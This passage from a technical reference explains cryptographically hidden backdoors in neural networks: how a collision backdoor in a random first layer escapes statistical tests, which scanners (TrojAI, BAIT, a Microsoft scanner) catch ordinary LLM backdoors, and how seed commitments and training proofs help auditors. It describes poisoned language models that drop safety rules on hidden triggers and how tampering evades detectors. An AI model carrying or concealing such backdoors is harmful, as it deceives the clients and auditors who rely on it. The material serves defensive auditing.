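This is greater than 1 when q is above 2^(−n/m). For 10 rows and 100 columns, q reaches this limit when κ is about 0.0012. So an ordinary random matrix of that size shrinks some sign vectors several hundred times more than it shrinks a typical sign vector.

No honest procedure in this class produces networks without collisions, and a client who demanded such a network would be asking for something that hardly ever exists. Listing the collisions would not help much either. Even if an auditor with unlimited time found every sign vector that the delivered first layer shrinks this much, the list would look much the same as one for an honest network, and the auditor could not tell from it which vector, if any, the trainer knew.

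The harm therefore lies in secret knowledge. An honest trainer delivers a network with collisions that nobody can find, while a dishonest one delivers almost the same network and records one collision vector. Only this difference in knowledge depends on computational hardness. If someone found an efficient algorithm for computing collision vectors, the tampering would remain undetectable, but the key would give no advantage because anyone could compute one. By contrast, breaking the hardness assumption behind the 2022 white-box constructions would make their tampering detectable.

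### Why the two distributions are close

The tampered first layer follows the honest Gaussian distribution conditioned on a randomly chosen sign vector z being one of the vectors that N counts. It is tempting to conclude that nothing has changed, since nearly every honest matrix has such vectors anyway. But matrices differ in how many they have. One with twice as many can arise from twice as many keys, so the tampered procedure produces it twice as often. Bogdanov and colleagues show that the tampered density is exactly

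$$T(A) = H(A)\cdot\frac{N(A)}{\mathbb{E}[N]}.$$

The two distributions are therefore close if N hardly varies from one honest matrix to another. Suppose half the honest matrices had 99 such vectors and the other half had 101. The tampered procedure would then produce a matrix with 101 vectors 50.5% of the time instead of 50%, so the total variation distance would be 0.005.

To bound the real variation, the proof compares the average of N² with the square of the average. The logarithm of that ratio equals the Rényi divergence of order 2 between the distributions, which in turn bounds the total variation distance. The average of N² counts pairs of sign vectors that the same matrix shrinks. If two vectors agree in a entries and disagree in n − a, their overlap is ρ = (2a − n)/n, and the ratio is

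$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[N^2]}{\mathbb{E}[N]^2} = \mathbb{E}_\rho\!\left[\left(\frac{\Pr\big(|Z'|\le\kappa \,\big|\, |Z|\le\kappa\big)}{\Pr\big(|Z|\le\kappa\big)}\right)^{m}\,\right].$$

Here Z and Z′ are standard normal variables with correlation ρ, and the outer average runs over the overlap of two random sign vectors. The fraction is the probability that a row shrinks the second vector given that it shrinks the first, divided by the unconditional probability that it shrinks the second. If the two events were independent, the fraction and the whole ratio would both be 1.

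The fraction is never more than 1/√(1 − ρ²). Two random sign vectors are almost perpendicular, with ρ² around 1/n, so for a typical pair the fraction exceeds 1 by only about 1/(2n). Raising it to the power m gives an excess of about m/(2n). Pairs that nearly coincide have a much larger fraction, but they are so rare that their contribution is exponentially small in m, provided that κ is no smaller than a constant times 2^(−n/m). Altogether the paper obtains

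$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[N^2]}{\mathbb{E}[N]^2} \;\le\; 1 + O\!\left(\frac{m}{n}\log\frac{n}{m} + e^{-\Omega(m)}\right).$$

The paper calls it somewhat surprising that nearly perpendicular pairs cause most of the variation. Each such pair contributes almost nothing, but almost all pairs are nearly perpendicular.

This bounds the distance for the first layer, and the data processing inequality extends the bound to the finished network.

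Cryptographers have long planted secret solutions in random-looking instances, usually by using algebraic structure. Miklós Ajtai's lattice-based hash function is also a matrix multiplication, but in modular arithmetic, where the outputs for two different inputs are independent, so the number of solutions varies little. Over the real numbers, nearby inputs have nearby outputs. This property makes embeddings useful, but it also meant that the new proof needed a different analysis.

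Earlier work on the symmetric perceptron, a model from statistical physics, studied the same question about random matrices. In *Proof of the Contiguity Conjecture and Lognormal Limit for the Symmetric Perceptron* (2021), Abbe, Li and Sly compared honest and planted matrices whose entries are all +1 or −1, with m a fixed fraction of n. They showed that, as long as solutions exist, any event whose probability tends to zero under one distribution also does so under the other. No test can therefore become perfect as the matrices grow, although its advantage need not vanish. Bogdanov and colleagues require m/n to shrink, and under that condition the advantage of every test shrinks too.

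### Why outsiders cannot find the collisions

For a single row, the best known efficient method is the differencing algorithm that Narendra Karmarkar and Richard Karp published in 1982. It repeatedly replaces the two largest numbers in the list with their difference, which amounts to putting them on opposite sides. The final imbalance is about 2^(−c·log² n) for some constant c, far larger than the smallest possible imbalance of about 2⁻ⁿ. For many rows, efficient algorithms reach a κ of order √(m/n), compared with 2^(−n/m) for the best solutions.

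*Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices* (Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2025) gives a reduction from lattice problems that turns any efficient solver for random matrices into a method for finding short vectors in every lattice, including the hardest. This is a stronger reason to think the problem is hard than the gap between what exists and what known algorithms find, which could simply mean that nobody has thought of a better algorithm. For a lattice in m dimensions, the reduction works roughly as follows.

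1. Draw n vectors from a wide normal distribution and record only where each one falls within a cell of the lattice. If the distribution is wide enough, these positions are almost uniform, whatever the lattice looks like.
2. Make the positions the columns of a matrix and give it to the solver. Its answer is a choice of signs for which the combined positions nearly cancel.
3. Combine the original vectors with the same signs. The result lies very close to a lattice point, and a small correction reaches that point exactly. If the solver's answer was good enough, the point is closer to the origin than the vectors that described the lattice at the start.

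The solver receives a nearly random matrix in every case, so it cannot fail only on difficult lattices. The argument requires n to be larger than m by a polynomial factor. In that range, it shows that the √(m/n) achieved by known algorithms is close to the best any efficient algorithm can do. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan leave open whether similar hardness holds when n and m grow in proportion. For a single row, the result needs a stronger assumption, that approximating short lattice vectors takes subexponential time even with very large approximation factors.

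An outsider looking for collisions has more freedom than this, because the difference between two inputs can be any vector of bounded whole numbers, including zeros. Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues studied this version in *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (2025). The best known efficient algorithms find a vector that shrinks to about √(m/n)/B of its original length. The lattice reduction rules out any efficient algorithm that gets much below 1/(B√n), which leaves a gap of roughly √m between the algorithms and the proof. There is also evidence that the problem is hard in part of this gap, because good solutions cannot lie at certain intermediate angles from one another. This obstructs algorithms that fix the entries one at a time as they read the columns.

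These results are about honest matrices, but an outsider attacking the backdoor faces a tampered one. If an algorithm finds collisions in a tampered network with probability p, the bound on the Rényi divergence D₂ implies that it finds them in honest networks with probability at least p²/e^(D₂). With D₂ near zero, success on 1% of tampered networks would mean success on at least about one honest network in 10,000, still more often than the lattice assumption allows. The bound that hides the tampering from the auditor therefore also protects the key from other attackers.

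Bogdanov and colleagues assume that plain Learning With Errors is hard, so the November 2026 quantum attack on structured lattices does not apply. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports that the search found no better quantum attack on mainstream unstructured systems, and no better classical attack on mainstream systems of either kind. However, the lattice in the reduction has only m dimensions, so this argument does not establish security for a first layer with ten rows, however many columns it has.

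### Proof of ownership

A trainer can also use the key honestly, to prove that it trained a model. The trainer publishes z, and a verifier runs the model on the all-zero input and on z and checks that the two outputs nearly coincide. The verifier needs only two queries and no access to the weights. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, an efficient impostor who has the complete model has only a negligible probability of producing a vector that passes. The mark barely reduces the model's quality, because the marked model is statistically close to an unmarked one.

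The proof works only once because it reveals z to everyone, and anyone who knows z can generate collisions. Zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that someone knows a secret without revealing it, would make the proof reusable. Bogdanov and colleagues expect them to be practical here because the check is simple. The guarantee covers only the exact weights that the trainer released, so it does not hold if a thief changes the first layer before claiming the model.

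### The squared norm as a test

The distance in the theorem is small but not zero, and a very simple test picks up the difference. The auditor adds up the squares of all the entries in the first layer, as in the test that works against the 2022 ReLU backdoor. In an honest matrix, each of the mn entries contributes 1 on average, so the sum has mean mn and standard deviation √(2mn). A tampered row has almost no component along the key, so one of its n independent directions contributes nearly nothing. The average drops by almost 1 per row, or m in total. Measured in standard deviations, the shift is

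$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{2mn}} = \sqrt{\frac{m}{2n}}.$$

Bogdanov and colleagues prove that an auditor can gain an advantage of order √(m/n), without a key or any hard computation, by raising an alarm whenever the sum is at most mn − m/2. Their upper bound on the distance is therefore tight up to a logarithmic factor, and no sharper analysis of the same construction could show that the distance is negligible.

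The paper gives no figures for particular sizes, so those below are this reference's own calculations, using a normal approximation. The network in the paper's demonstration has a first layer of 256 by 784. For an honest matrix of that size, the sum of squares averages 200,704 with a standard deviation of about 634. Tampering lowers the average by up to 256, or 0.40 standard deviations. The test raises an alarm on about 58% of tampered models and 42% of honest ones, an advantage of 16 percentage points. If the auditor tolerates only 1% false alarms, the test catches fewer than 3% of tampered models.

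Averaging over 100 independent models from the same provider raises the shift to about four standard deviations and the advantage to about 96 points. With stronger compression, such as when m/n is 1/1000, the advantage for one model is 0.9 points, and a shift of two standard deviations requires about 8,000 models. The table compares several sizes. Its strength column gives 2^(n/m)/√(nm), leaving out constants and the distortion of the later layers.

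| First layer (m by n) | Strength in the theorem | Advantage on one model | Models for a shift of two standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 256 by 784 | 0.02 | 16 points | about 25 |
| 1,000 by 10,000 | 0.3 | 9 points | 80 |
| 100 by 10,000 | about 10²⁷ | 3 points | 800 |
| 1,000 by 1,000,000 | about 10²⁹⁶ | 0.9 points | 8,000 |

Where the test works well, the theorem does not promise a useful backdoor in the first place.

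A more elaborate test would probably not help the auditor much. The square of the shift is m/(2n), which is also the leading term in the relative variance of N. The sum of squares therefore seems to capture nearly all of the matrix's information about tampering, at least when m is large and m/n is small.

A provider who reuses a key quickly loses this protection. Eight tampered networks of the demonstration's size that share a key have a total of 2,048 rows in 784 dimensions, all nearly perpendicular to that key. Standard linear algebra can find the key's direction, whereas no direction would be nearly perpendicular to that many honest rows.

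### What the experiments show

Bogdanov and colleagues built the 256-by-784 network to show that useful learning is possible under the three constraints. They trained it on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale images of clothing in ten categories, and added a penalty that kept the later weight matrices well-conditioned. A linear classifier using the network's embeddings classified about 89% of test images correctly, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. Adding the key can push pixels beyond black or white, so they compressed the images towards grey to leave room, and accuracy dropped to about 86.5%. In their example, an ankle boot and its altered version are much closer together in the embedding than two different boots are.

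The demonstration does not show a backdoor that is both strong and statistically undetectable. The paper reports that, depending on the parameters, the altered image can be orders of magnitude closer to the original than other images of its category are, but it leaves the total variation distance for such parameters to future work. At this size, honest matrices no longer have suitable sign vectors once κ falls below about 0.15. A key at that limit would still move the first layer's output by about 39, whereas anyone without a key can move it by only about 16 by changing one pixel by one unit.

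A second experiment compared a planted vector with vectors an outsider could find. Each matrix A had 100 columns and 10, 20 or 30 rows, and the outsider's vectors could have entries of −1, 0 and +1. One method took the shortest column. Another went through the columns in order, choosing each entry to keep the running total small, and a third rounded an exact solution of Ax = 0. The last two methods come from the 2025 paper by Bogdanov and colleagues, and each had 100 attempts.

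| Rows | Planted vector | Shortest column | Column by column | Rounding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

The entries give the size of Az, so smaller is better. Bogdanov and colleagues put the strength at roughly 10⁹. Against the best of the three methods, it is between 2 × 10⁸ and 4 × 10⁸, which is still very large.

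But the statistical guarantee does not hold there. With 10 rows and κ at 10⁻⁹, the expected number of suitable sign vectors in an honest matrix is about 10⁻⁶¹, and it shrinks further with more rows. Because a tampered matrix always has one, an auditor who tried all 2¹⁰⁰ sign vectors could tell tampered matrices from honest ones almost without error, so the total variation distance is nearly 1. The proof that outsiders cannot find the key also fails, because it relied on the two distributions being close.

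Some efficient algorithms do exploit this. If κ is small enough, the planted vector stands out so clearly that the LLL lattice-reduction algorithm recovers it. In tests with up to 50 columns and three tenths as many rows, LLL failed when κ was at least 10^(−m/3), where m is the number of rows. For 15 rows, that threshold is 10⁻⁵. The paper predicts that beyond 50 columns, rounding errors will defeat LLL at any κ, but an attacker could reduce those errors by computing with more digits if the delivered weights contained them.

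Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that only inefficient tests can tell tampered and honest networks apart in this range, but they leave the question open. The tampering cannot meet the strict cryptographic standard, because an efficient auditor can use the sum of squares to gain the same small advantage however small κ is. That advantage is between 9 and 15 percentage points for the matrices in the experiment. It is not known whether any efficient test can do much better.

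## What an auditor can conclude from inspecting a delivered model

Suppose the bank runs a test on its loan classifier and the test raises no alarm. How much this should reassure the bank depends on the test's alarm rates, t on tampered models and u on honest ones. By Bayes' rule, a clean result multiplies the odds of tampering by

$$\frac{1-t}{1-u}.$$

If a model passes a test that catches 90% of tampered models and never raises a false alarm, the odds that it was tampered with fall to a tenth of their previous value. If the test flags tampered models at the same rate (t) as honest ones (u), passing it leaves the odds unchanged. The auditor can estimate u by running the test on honest models. Estimating t is much harder because it depends on how the provider tampered.

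### What a clean result is worth

Most published backdoors come with no proof that they are undetectable, so researchers estimate a test's detection rate, t, by planting known backdoors in many models and counting how many the test catches. A clean result is about as reliable as that rate suggests, provided that any backdoor in the inspected model resembles the planted ones.

If a backdoor is computationally undetectable, every efficient test is almost as likely to give a clean result on a backdoored model as on an honest one, so a clean result is practically no evidence that the model is honest. More computing time or a better test helps only if it is enough to solve the hard problem on which the guarantee rests. Access to the model's internals helps if the guarantee covers only black-box auditors, as it does for the signature-checking backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues.

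A passed test multiplies the odds that a model is backdoored by some factor. This factor is the probability that a backdoored model passes divided by the probability that a clean one does. If the backdoor is statistically undetectable, with total variation distance d between the distributions of clean and backdoored models, the factor is at least 1 − d/(1 − u) for every test, where u is the probability that the test wrongly flags a clean model. This bound is about 0.95 when d and u are both 0.05. The auditor can learn more only by inspecting more models.

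| Would it help to have ... | No guarantee of hiding | Computational hiding | Statistical hiding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| more computing time? | Often | Only enough to solve the hard problem, which may be feasible at small sizes | Only to run the best test, whose advantage is at most d |
| better tests? | Yes | Only if they break the assumption | Up to an advantage of d |
| more models from the provider? | Often | No, if each has a fresh key | Yes, unless d is zero, but it may take thousands |
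| access to the weights? | Often | Only if the guarantee is black-box | No, if the guarantee is white-box |

An auditor rarely knows which column applies, so a report that a model "passed" is incomplete unless it states which kinds of backdoor the test can detect and how often it detects them.

### Six tests on a working backdoor

Collins and colleagues built the CLWE backdoor for cosine networks and tested whether it could be detected. Their main network had 64 inputs, 1,200 features and a key with 10 nonzero entries. The key reversed 87% of decisions, while a random fake key reversed 49%, as expected by chance. Choosing parameters that made the layers hidden in the weights thinner raised the real key's rate to 99.8%. The backdoored network's accuracy on ordinary data was 68.8%, compared with 68.4% for a clean network.

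Six tests were run, three on the weights and three on the outputs. The p-value in the table is the probability that an honest model would give a result at least as extreme as the one observed.

| Test | What it examines | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Whether the weights follow the standard normal distribution | p = 0.394 |
| Shapiro–Wilk | Whether the weights follow any normal distribution | p = 0.178 |
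| Marchenko–Pastur | Whether the weights vary unusually in some direction | No outliers |
| Output scores | Whether they are distributed as in a clean model | p = 0.081 |
| Base rate | Whether positive decisions are as common as in a clean model | p = 0.737 |
| Margin shape | Whether confidence is distributed as in a clean model, after rescaling | p = 0.306 |

None of them rejected at the 5% level. Two of the tests, repeated at ten combinations of sizes, gave no p-value below 0.076.

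The three weight tests were almost bound to come out as they did, because they examine only single weights and variances. Tampering barely changes the variances, and each single weight mixes the secret direction with several others, which smooths out the layers along the secret direction.

To check whether their output tests were too weak, Collins and colleagues compared two independently trained clean models and again found no rejections. They argued that a test with power should have rejected sometimes, because two such models are never identical. But the tests compare distributions, and two clean models come from the same distribution, so a good test should not reject. The comparison therefore checks the false-alarm rate. To measure power, they would have needed models with a known difference of the kind a backdoor might cause.

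No test searched for the secret direction, where the evidence lies. At the smallest size in the experiments, with 64 inputs and a key with 5 nonzero entries, a search looks feasible. There are about 7.6 million ways to choose the five positions, and for each choice, a grid of about a million vectors contains one close enough to the key for the layers to stand out in 1,200 rows. A single graphics processor could probably check all of these candidates, roughly 10¹³, in a day or so. At the largest size, with 128 inputs and 40 nonzero entries, the same search would have to check more than 10¹⁰⁰ candidates, although a cleverer method might need far fewer.

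Collins and colleagues do not claim that these sizes are secure, and they note that none of their tests used queries based on earlier answers. Their experiments show that ordinary numerical software is enough to build the backdoor. The argument that the backdoor is undetectable still depends on the 2022 proof and the lattice assumption.

### A normality test with no power

Bogdanov and colleagues tested a tampered matrix with 100 columns and 30 rows. At this size and key strength, the honest and tampered distributions are almost as far apart as two distributions can be. Yet the D'Agostino–Pearson normality test gave a p-value above 0.1 for every row, which they called strong evidence of normality.

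In these experiments the key was a vector of ones, so tampering makes the entries of each row add up to almost exactly zero, whereas the sum of an honest row has a standard deviation of 10. The D'Agostino–Pearson test measures how lopsided and heavy-tailed the entries are after subtracting their mean. For normally distributed numbers, the deviations from the mean are independent of the mean. Forcing the mean to zero therefore does not change the distribution of the test's result, and the test's advantage is zero.

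Anyone who added up the entries of a row would notice the tampering at once. A real provider would choose a random pattern of signs, so the auditor would have to guess which entries to add and which to subtract.

The high p-values would be unusual even for an honest matrix. An honest matrix's p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about three of the 30 rows should have values below 0.1, and only about 4% of honest matrices have no such row. This kind of tampering does not affect the test, so the high values must be a coincidence.

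### TrojAI

The longest series of trials of backdoor scanners was TrojAI, which began work in 2020 as a programme of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. Test teams trained sets of clean and backdoored models and ran the competing teams' detectors on models that those teams had not seen.

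The main score was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector scores a random backdoored model higher for suspicion than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows the best scores for trigger inversion, which searches for an input or output pattern that reveals the backdoor. Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the programme's most successful approach.

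| Models | Years | Best AUC in each round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image classifiers | 2020–2022 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Text models for four tasks | 2021–2022 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Object detectors | 2022–2023 | 0.93 and 0.96 |
| Reinforcement-learning agents | 2023 | 1.00 in both rounds |
| Network-traffic classifiers | 2024 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | 2024 | 1.00 |

These scores imply that the backdoors met neither standard of undetectability. If a detector's advantage is at most J at every threshold, its AUC is at most 1 − (1 − J)²/2, so an AUC of 0.91 guarantees an advantage of at least 0.58 at some threshold. Each detector ran to completion in practice, so an efficient test separated the two kinds of model. The total variation distance between them was at least as large as the detector's advantage.

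BAIT, one of the detectors that scored 1.00 on language models, exploits a side effect of teaching a model to answer a trigger with a fixed sentence. Once the first word of that sentence appears, the model tends to complete the rest even without the trigger. BAIT tries every word fragment in the vocabulary as a possible beginning and flags the model if any leads to an unusually probable continuation.

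The perfect scores depended on which models the test teams admitted. A backdoored language model qualified only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. The test teams later ran four perfect-scoring detectors on 12 models whose triggers were less reliable. The results varied widely, and the worst was little better than guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, the same kind of change lowered the median detector's score by less than 0.05. Some attackers would accept an unreliable trigger, such as those who could try it many times.

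Reese and colleagues also found that detectors easily overfitted to the models of a particular round and were very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. Clean models also caused false alarms. Some had learned shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that an attacker could exploit much like a planted trigger. An auditor can therefore conclude from a trigger-inversion alarm that a model has a weakness, but not that anyone put it there.

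### Scanners in 2026

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or its effect. The scanner relies on language models' tendency to memorise the poisoned examples that taught them the backdoor.

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue, under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned training examples, trigger included.
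2. Collect the strings that recur most often in this output.
3. Place each candidate string in front of ordinary questions and measure three signs of a trigger: the rest of the prompt pays little attention to the string, the output becomes more predictable, and it departs from the model's usual answer.
4. Check whether any of the ten best candidates really changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 that made the model write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is small. A scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would raise none on 13 clean models about once in 18 attempts.

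Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on their fixed-sentence models. It detected between 43% and 92% of the backdoors in three model families and did not finish within 24 hours on a fourth. Detection rate and AUC are different measures, but this result is clearly worse than the perfect separation in TrojAI, even though these backdoors also fit BAIT's assumption of a fixed sentence.

The Microsoft scanner does not cover triggers that depend on meaning or context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) presents a method that can give auditors a lead on them. One of its test models dropped its safety rules when a request appeared between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. The method pointed to prompts that ask the model to play an archaic character. None of these prompts set off the backdoor, so the auditor learned roughly where to look but had no working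 trigger to show the provider.

### Why this record does not extend to hidden backdoors

These scanners succeed because ordinary backdoors leave traces. The Microsoft scanner needs memorised examples, and BAIT needs a fixed sentence. The CLWE backdoor and the collision backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues leave neither, because the provider trains on ordinary data and changes only the random numbers in the first layer. The theorems about these backdoors concern networks much simpler than language models, so the scanners have not been tested against them.

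A theorem in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) explains part of the difference. It applies to attackers who influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. Such an attacker has a secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers, and the model has to learn this rule in training. Anyone with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers just as well, so the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

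Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker and defender both succeeded when the rule depended on a single secret position in the input, but neither did better than chance when learning the rule meant solving a problem closely related to learning with errors.

The argument fails when a provider writes the secret directly into the weights or the random numbers, as in the cryptographic backdoors, because training then does not have to learn it. Kaneko's result also concerns reconstructing the rule from examples of triggers, which is a separate problem from detecting that a backdoor exists. An auditor with only a model file does not have such examples.

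Suppose that 1% of delivered models have an ordinary backdoor and 0.1% have a computationally undetectable one. If a scanner catches 88% of the ordinary backdoors without false alarms, about 0.12% of the models that pass will still have an ordinary backdoor, and about 0.1% will have an undetectable one. The scan is worth running because it removes about four fifths of the total risk. But undetectable backdoors now account for nearly half of the remaining risk, and running the same scanner again will not reduce their share.

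Official guidance also treats testing as useful but insufficient. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), writes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that most backdoor defences were designed for image classifiers with fixed triggers. It calls protection against tampering by suppliers a critical open problem. The taxonomy cites research showing that, without assumptions about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the training data. That finding is about poisoned data sets, whereas the cryptographic theorems are about finished models.

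In its risk-management advice, NIST notes that many defences lack provable guarantees and recommends considering measures beyond testing. The theoretical limits it cites there concern output filtering and adversarial prompts, so they do not establish what an auditor can learn from a model's weights. Reese and colleagues list cryptographically secure backdoors among the threats that future defences must address.

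### Reference copies, seeds and logs

The theorems limit what an auditor can learn from the model alone. An auditor who also has another source of information may detect tampering that no test of the weights would find.

The simplest check is to compare the model with a trusted copy of the same file. If the original publisher has posted a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file, the bank can compute the hash of its own copy and compare the two in seconds. This detects any change made after publication. It would expose the method of Choudhary and colleagues, which alters the weights of an existing classifier, unless the bank had ordered a modified version. In that case the hashes would differ whether the change was harmless noise or a backdoor. The comparison also can't detect tampering by the publisher before the hash was posted.

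A second model honestly trained on the same data is a poor substitute, because honest training runs also differ from one another. Collins and colleagues found that two clean cosine networks did not agree on individual inputs, so they compared overall rates of positive decisions instead.

The client has a stronger check if the contract fixes a pseudorandom generator and a seed before training starts, because only one first layer is then correct. The client can regenerate that layer and compare it with the delivered one. For the 256-by-784 network of Bogdanov and colleagues, the layer has about 200,000 numbers, which a laptop can produce in well under a second. This check detects both the cosine backdoor and the collision backdoor, because they replace these numbers.

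A 256-bit seed is far shorter than the layer, so almost no tampered layer has a seed that reproduces it. A list of the random numbers the provider used would not work, because the provider could hand over the tampered layer as the list. The check still depends on control over who chooses the seed.

Logs of the model's inputs can reveal a backdoor in use. Collins and colleagues point out that the key holder adds the same vector to every input, so the same change could recur across unrelated submissions. Suppose the bank keeps every application, and several customers are rejected and then submit a "cleaned" version. The difference between each customer's two versions is the backdoor key. Comparing every pair among 100,000 logged applications would take about five billion comparisons, which is feasible, and an identical change in the same few fields would stand out.

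An auditor can recover the key by subtracting an original application from its altered version, but only if the log contains the originals. Subtracting one altered application from another cancels the key, because both include it. With the signature backdoor, there is no recurring pattern to find, since each altered input can contain a new signature.

An auditor who has a candidate key can easily check it against the model. A working key is strong evidence of tampering, even for the collision backdoor, whose keys also exist in honest networks. By assumption, nobody can find such a key efficiently, so someone who uses one almost certainly got it from whoever planted the backdoor. The auditor can therefore use the log to settle whether the model was tampered with, even where unlimited analysis of the weights could not.

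### Testing an archived model again

A computationally hidden backdoor stays hidden only while the underlying problem is hard at the sizes the provider chose. A client who keeps the delivered file can test it again whenever someone publishes a better algorithm or computers become fast enough. Small instances will be broken first, and the smallest network of Collins and colleagues may already be breakable.

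The archive should hold the weights at their original precision. In a cosine network whose key has length 20, rounding the first-layer weights to 8 bits typically shifts a row's inner product with the key by about 0.2. This blurs the layers that the rows form along the key's direction, but they remain visible across thousands of rows. Rounding to 4 bits shifts the inner product by about 3, which erases them. That would also disable the backdoor in the compressed copy, but a later auditor with only that copy could not show that the version in use had one.

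The client should also keep the contract's description of the training procedure. Without it, a later auditor would not know which honest distribution to compare the weights with. A test that detects tampering years later may support a claim against the provider, but it cannot undo the loans the bank has approved in the meantime.

Statistical hiding holds against future algorithms, except for any part that depends on a pseudorandom generator, but it covers only the model file. A client who suspects this kind of backdoor therefore gains little by waiting for better algorithms and more by preserving input logs and collecting other models from the same provider, especially if the provider may have reused a key.

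## Checking the training process and removing backdoors without finding them

A client who cannot tell from a finished model whether it has been tampered with can ask the provider for evidence of how it trained the model. Cryptographers have developed proofs that a given program, run on given data, produced a given output, and checking such a proof takes far less work than running the program. If the contract specifies the code and the data, a provider who poisoned the data or added a signature check to the network could not produce a valid proof.

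The cosine and collision backdoors would pass this check. Training computes the weights w from the data D and a list of random numbers r,

$$w = \mathrm{Train}(D, r),$$

and an ordinary proof establishes only that the equation holds for some r. The dishonest provider draws r from the wrong distribution and then follows the agreed procedure exactly, so the equation is true and the proof is valid. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that somebody also has to vouch for the random numbers. They name three ways to do this: the client supplies them, the provider proves that it sampled them correctly, or several parties generate them together.

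### Who draws the random numbers

In the first arrangement, the bank and Snoogle agree on the code and the data, and then the bank draws r and sends it to Snoogle. Snoogle returns a model and a proof that it used this r. But the bank knows r first, so it could plant a backdoor of its own, which matters if a regulator or the bank's customers also rely on the model.

The second arrangement needs a source of randomness outside the provider's control, because nobody can tell from a number alone whether it was chosen at random. A random draw is exactly as likely to produce a string of 256 zeros as any other string of that length. Snoogle could, for example, compute its random numbers from the result of a public lottery drawn after both sides had signed the contract, and anyone could check the calculation.

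The third arrangement goes back to Manuel Blum's 1981 protocol for flipping a coin over the telephone. A two-party version works as follows.

1. Snoogle picks a random string a and sends the bank a commitment to it. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: the bank cannot read a, and Snoogle can no longer change it.
2. The bank picks a random string b and sends it openly.
3. Snoogle opens the commitment, and both sides add a and b bit by bit to get the seed.

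The seed is random as long as either Snoogle or the bank honestly picks its value at random, whatever the other does, because Snoogle has to fix a before the bank chooses b, and the bank has to choose b without knowing a. Protocols with more parties also need only one honest participant.

All three arrangements work against both statistical and computational hiding because they do not rely on testing the weights. If false proofs pass with probability at most ε and the provider always delivers, the distribution of accepted models is within total variation distance ε of the distribution of honest ones. Practical proofs and commitments assume that the cheating party has limited computing power. But the cheating would have to happen during the exchange, so an algorithm discovered ten years later cannot change how the model was produced.

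The three arrangements also deprive the provider of the secret knowledge that the collision backdoor requires. If someone else samples the first layer, the provider can't find a collision any more easily than an outsider can.

In practice the parties would agree on a short seed and a generator that expands it, so they must also trust the generator. Goldwasser and colleagues cite Dual EC DRBG, a standardised generator in which researchers found a possible backdoor.

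### A provider who tries many seeds

If Snoogle chooses the seed alone, it can try many and keep its favourite. It may even get several attempts in the coin-flipping protocol, because it learns the seed before the bank does and can claim that its computer crashed.

Trying K seeds raises the probability of any particular outcome by at most a factor of K, which is far too little to recreate the cosine backdoor. Suppose Snoogle picks a key in advance and looks for an honestly generated first layer of 1,200 rows whose inner products with the key all lie within 0.01 of a half-integer. Each seed has a probability of about 0.02¹²⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰³⁹, of producing one. Searching seeds can't recreate the collision backdoor either. With a trillion seeds and 256 rows, Snoogle could expect to find a layer in which its chosen vector moves no output by more than 1.6 standard deviations. In an ordinary layer,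 the largest of the 256 movements is about 3 standard deviations, so the search reduces it by less than a factor of two.

Snoogle could, however, arrange smaller favours with little computation. Suppose ten borderline applicants each have an independent, even chance of approval, depending on the seed. About one seed in 1,024 then produces a classifier that approves all ten. Snoogle could find such a seed by training the classifier about a thousand times, and the run it submits would pass every check. To prevent this, the contract has to fix everything else before anyone draws the seed, and a provider whose run fails has to repeat it with the same seed.

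### A provider who chooses the method

Goldwasser and colleagues consider another limit more serious than the extra computation. Their three remedies apply only when the client specifies the whole procedure and lacks just the computers to run it. If the client also buys expertise, the provider chooses the architecture, the training recipe and perhaps the data, so the client has no independent description of honest training to check against. A proof can confirm that Snoogle followed the procedure it declared, but not that the procedure is harmless. If Snoogle supplied poisoned data, a perfect proof that it trained on that data would not protect the client.

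### What verified training costs

Proving that training took place is much harder than proving that a finished model gave a certain answer. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) attributes this to the length of training runs, their use of randomness and the dependence of each step on the one before. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical with current techniques to prove every step of training a large language model. They cite a system called Kaizen, which needs about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of VGG-11, a small image classifier. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take more than three months.

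Proofs take less computation when training changes only a small part of the model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers adapters, small sets of extra weights that a trainer adds to a frozen model. Proving one training step took about 17 seconds for the smaller of two adapter sizes and 31 seconds for the larger. Proving an epoch of 10,000 steps would therefore take about two days at the smaller size. Checking the final proof took less than a fifth of a second on a laptop.

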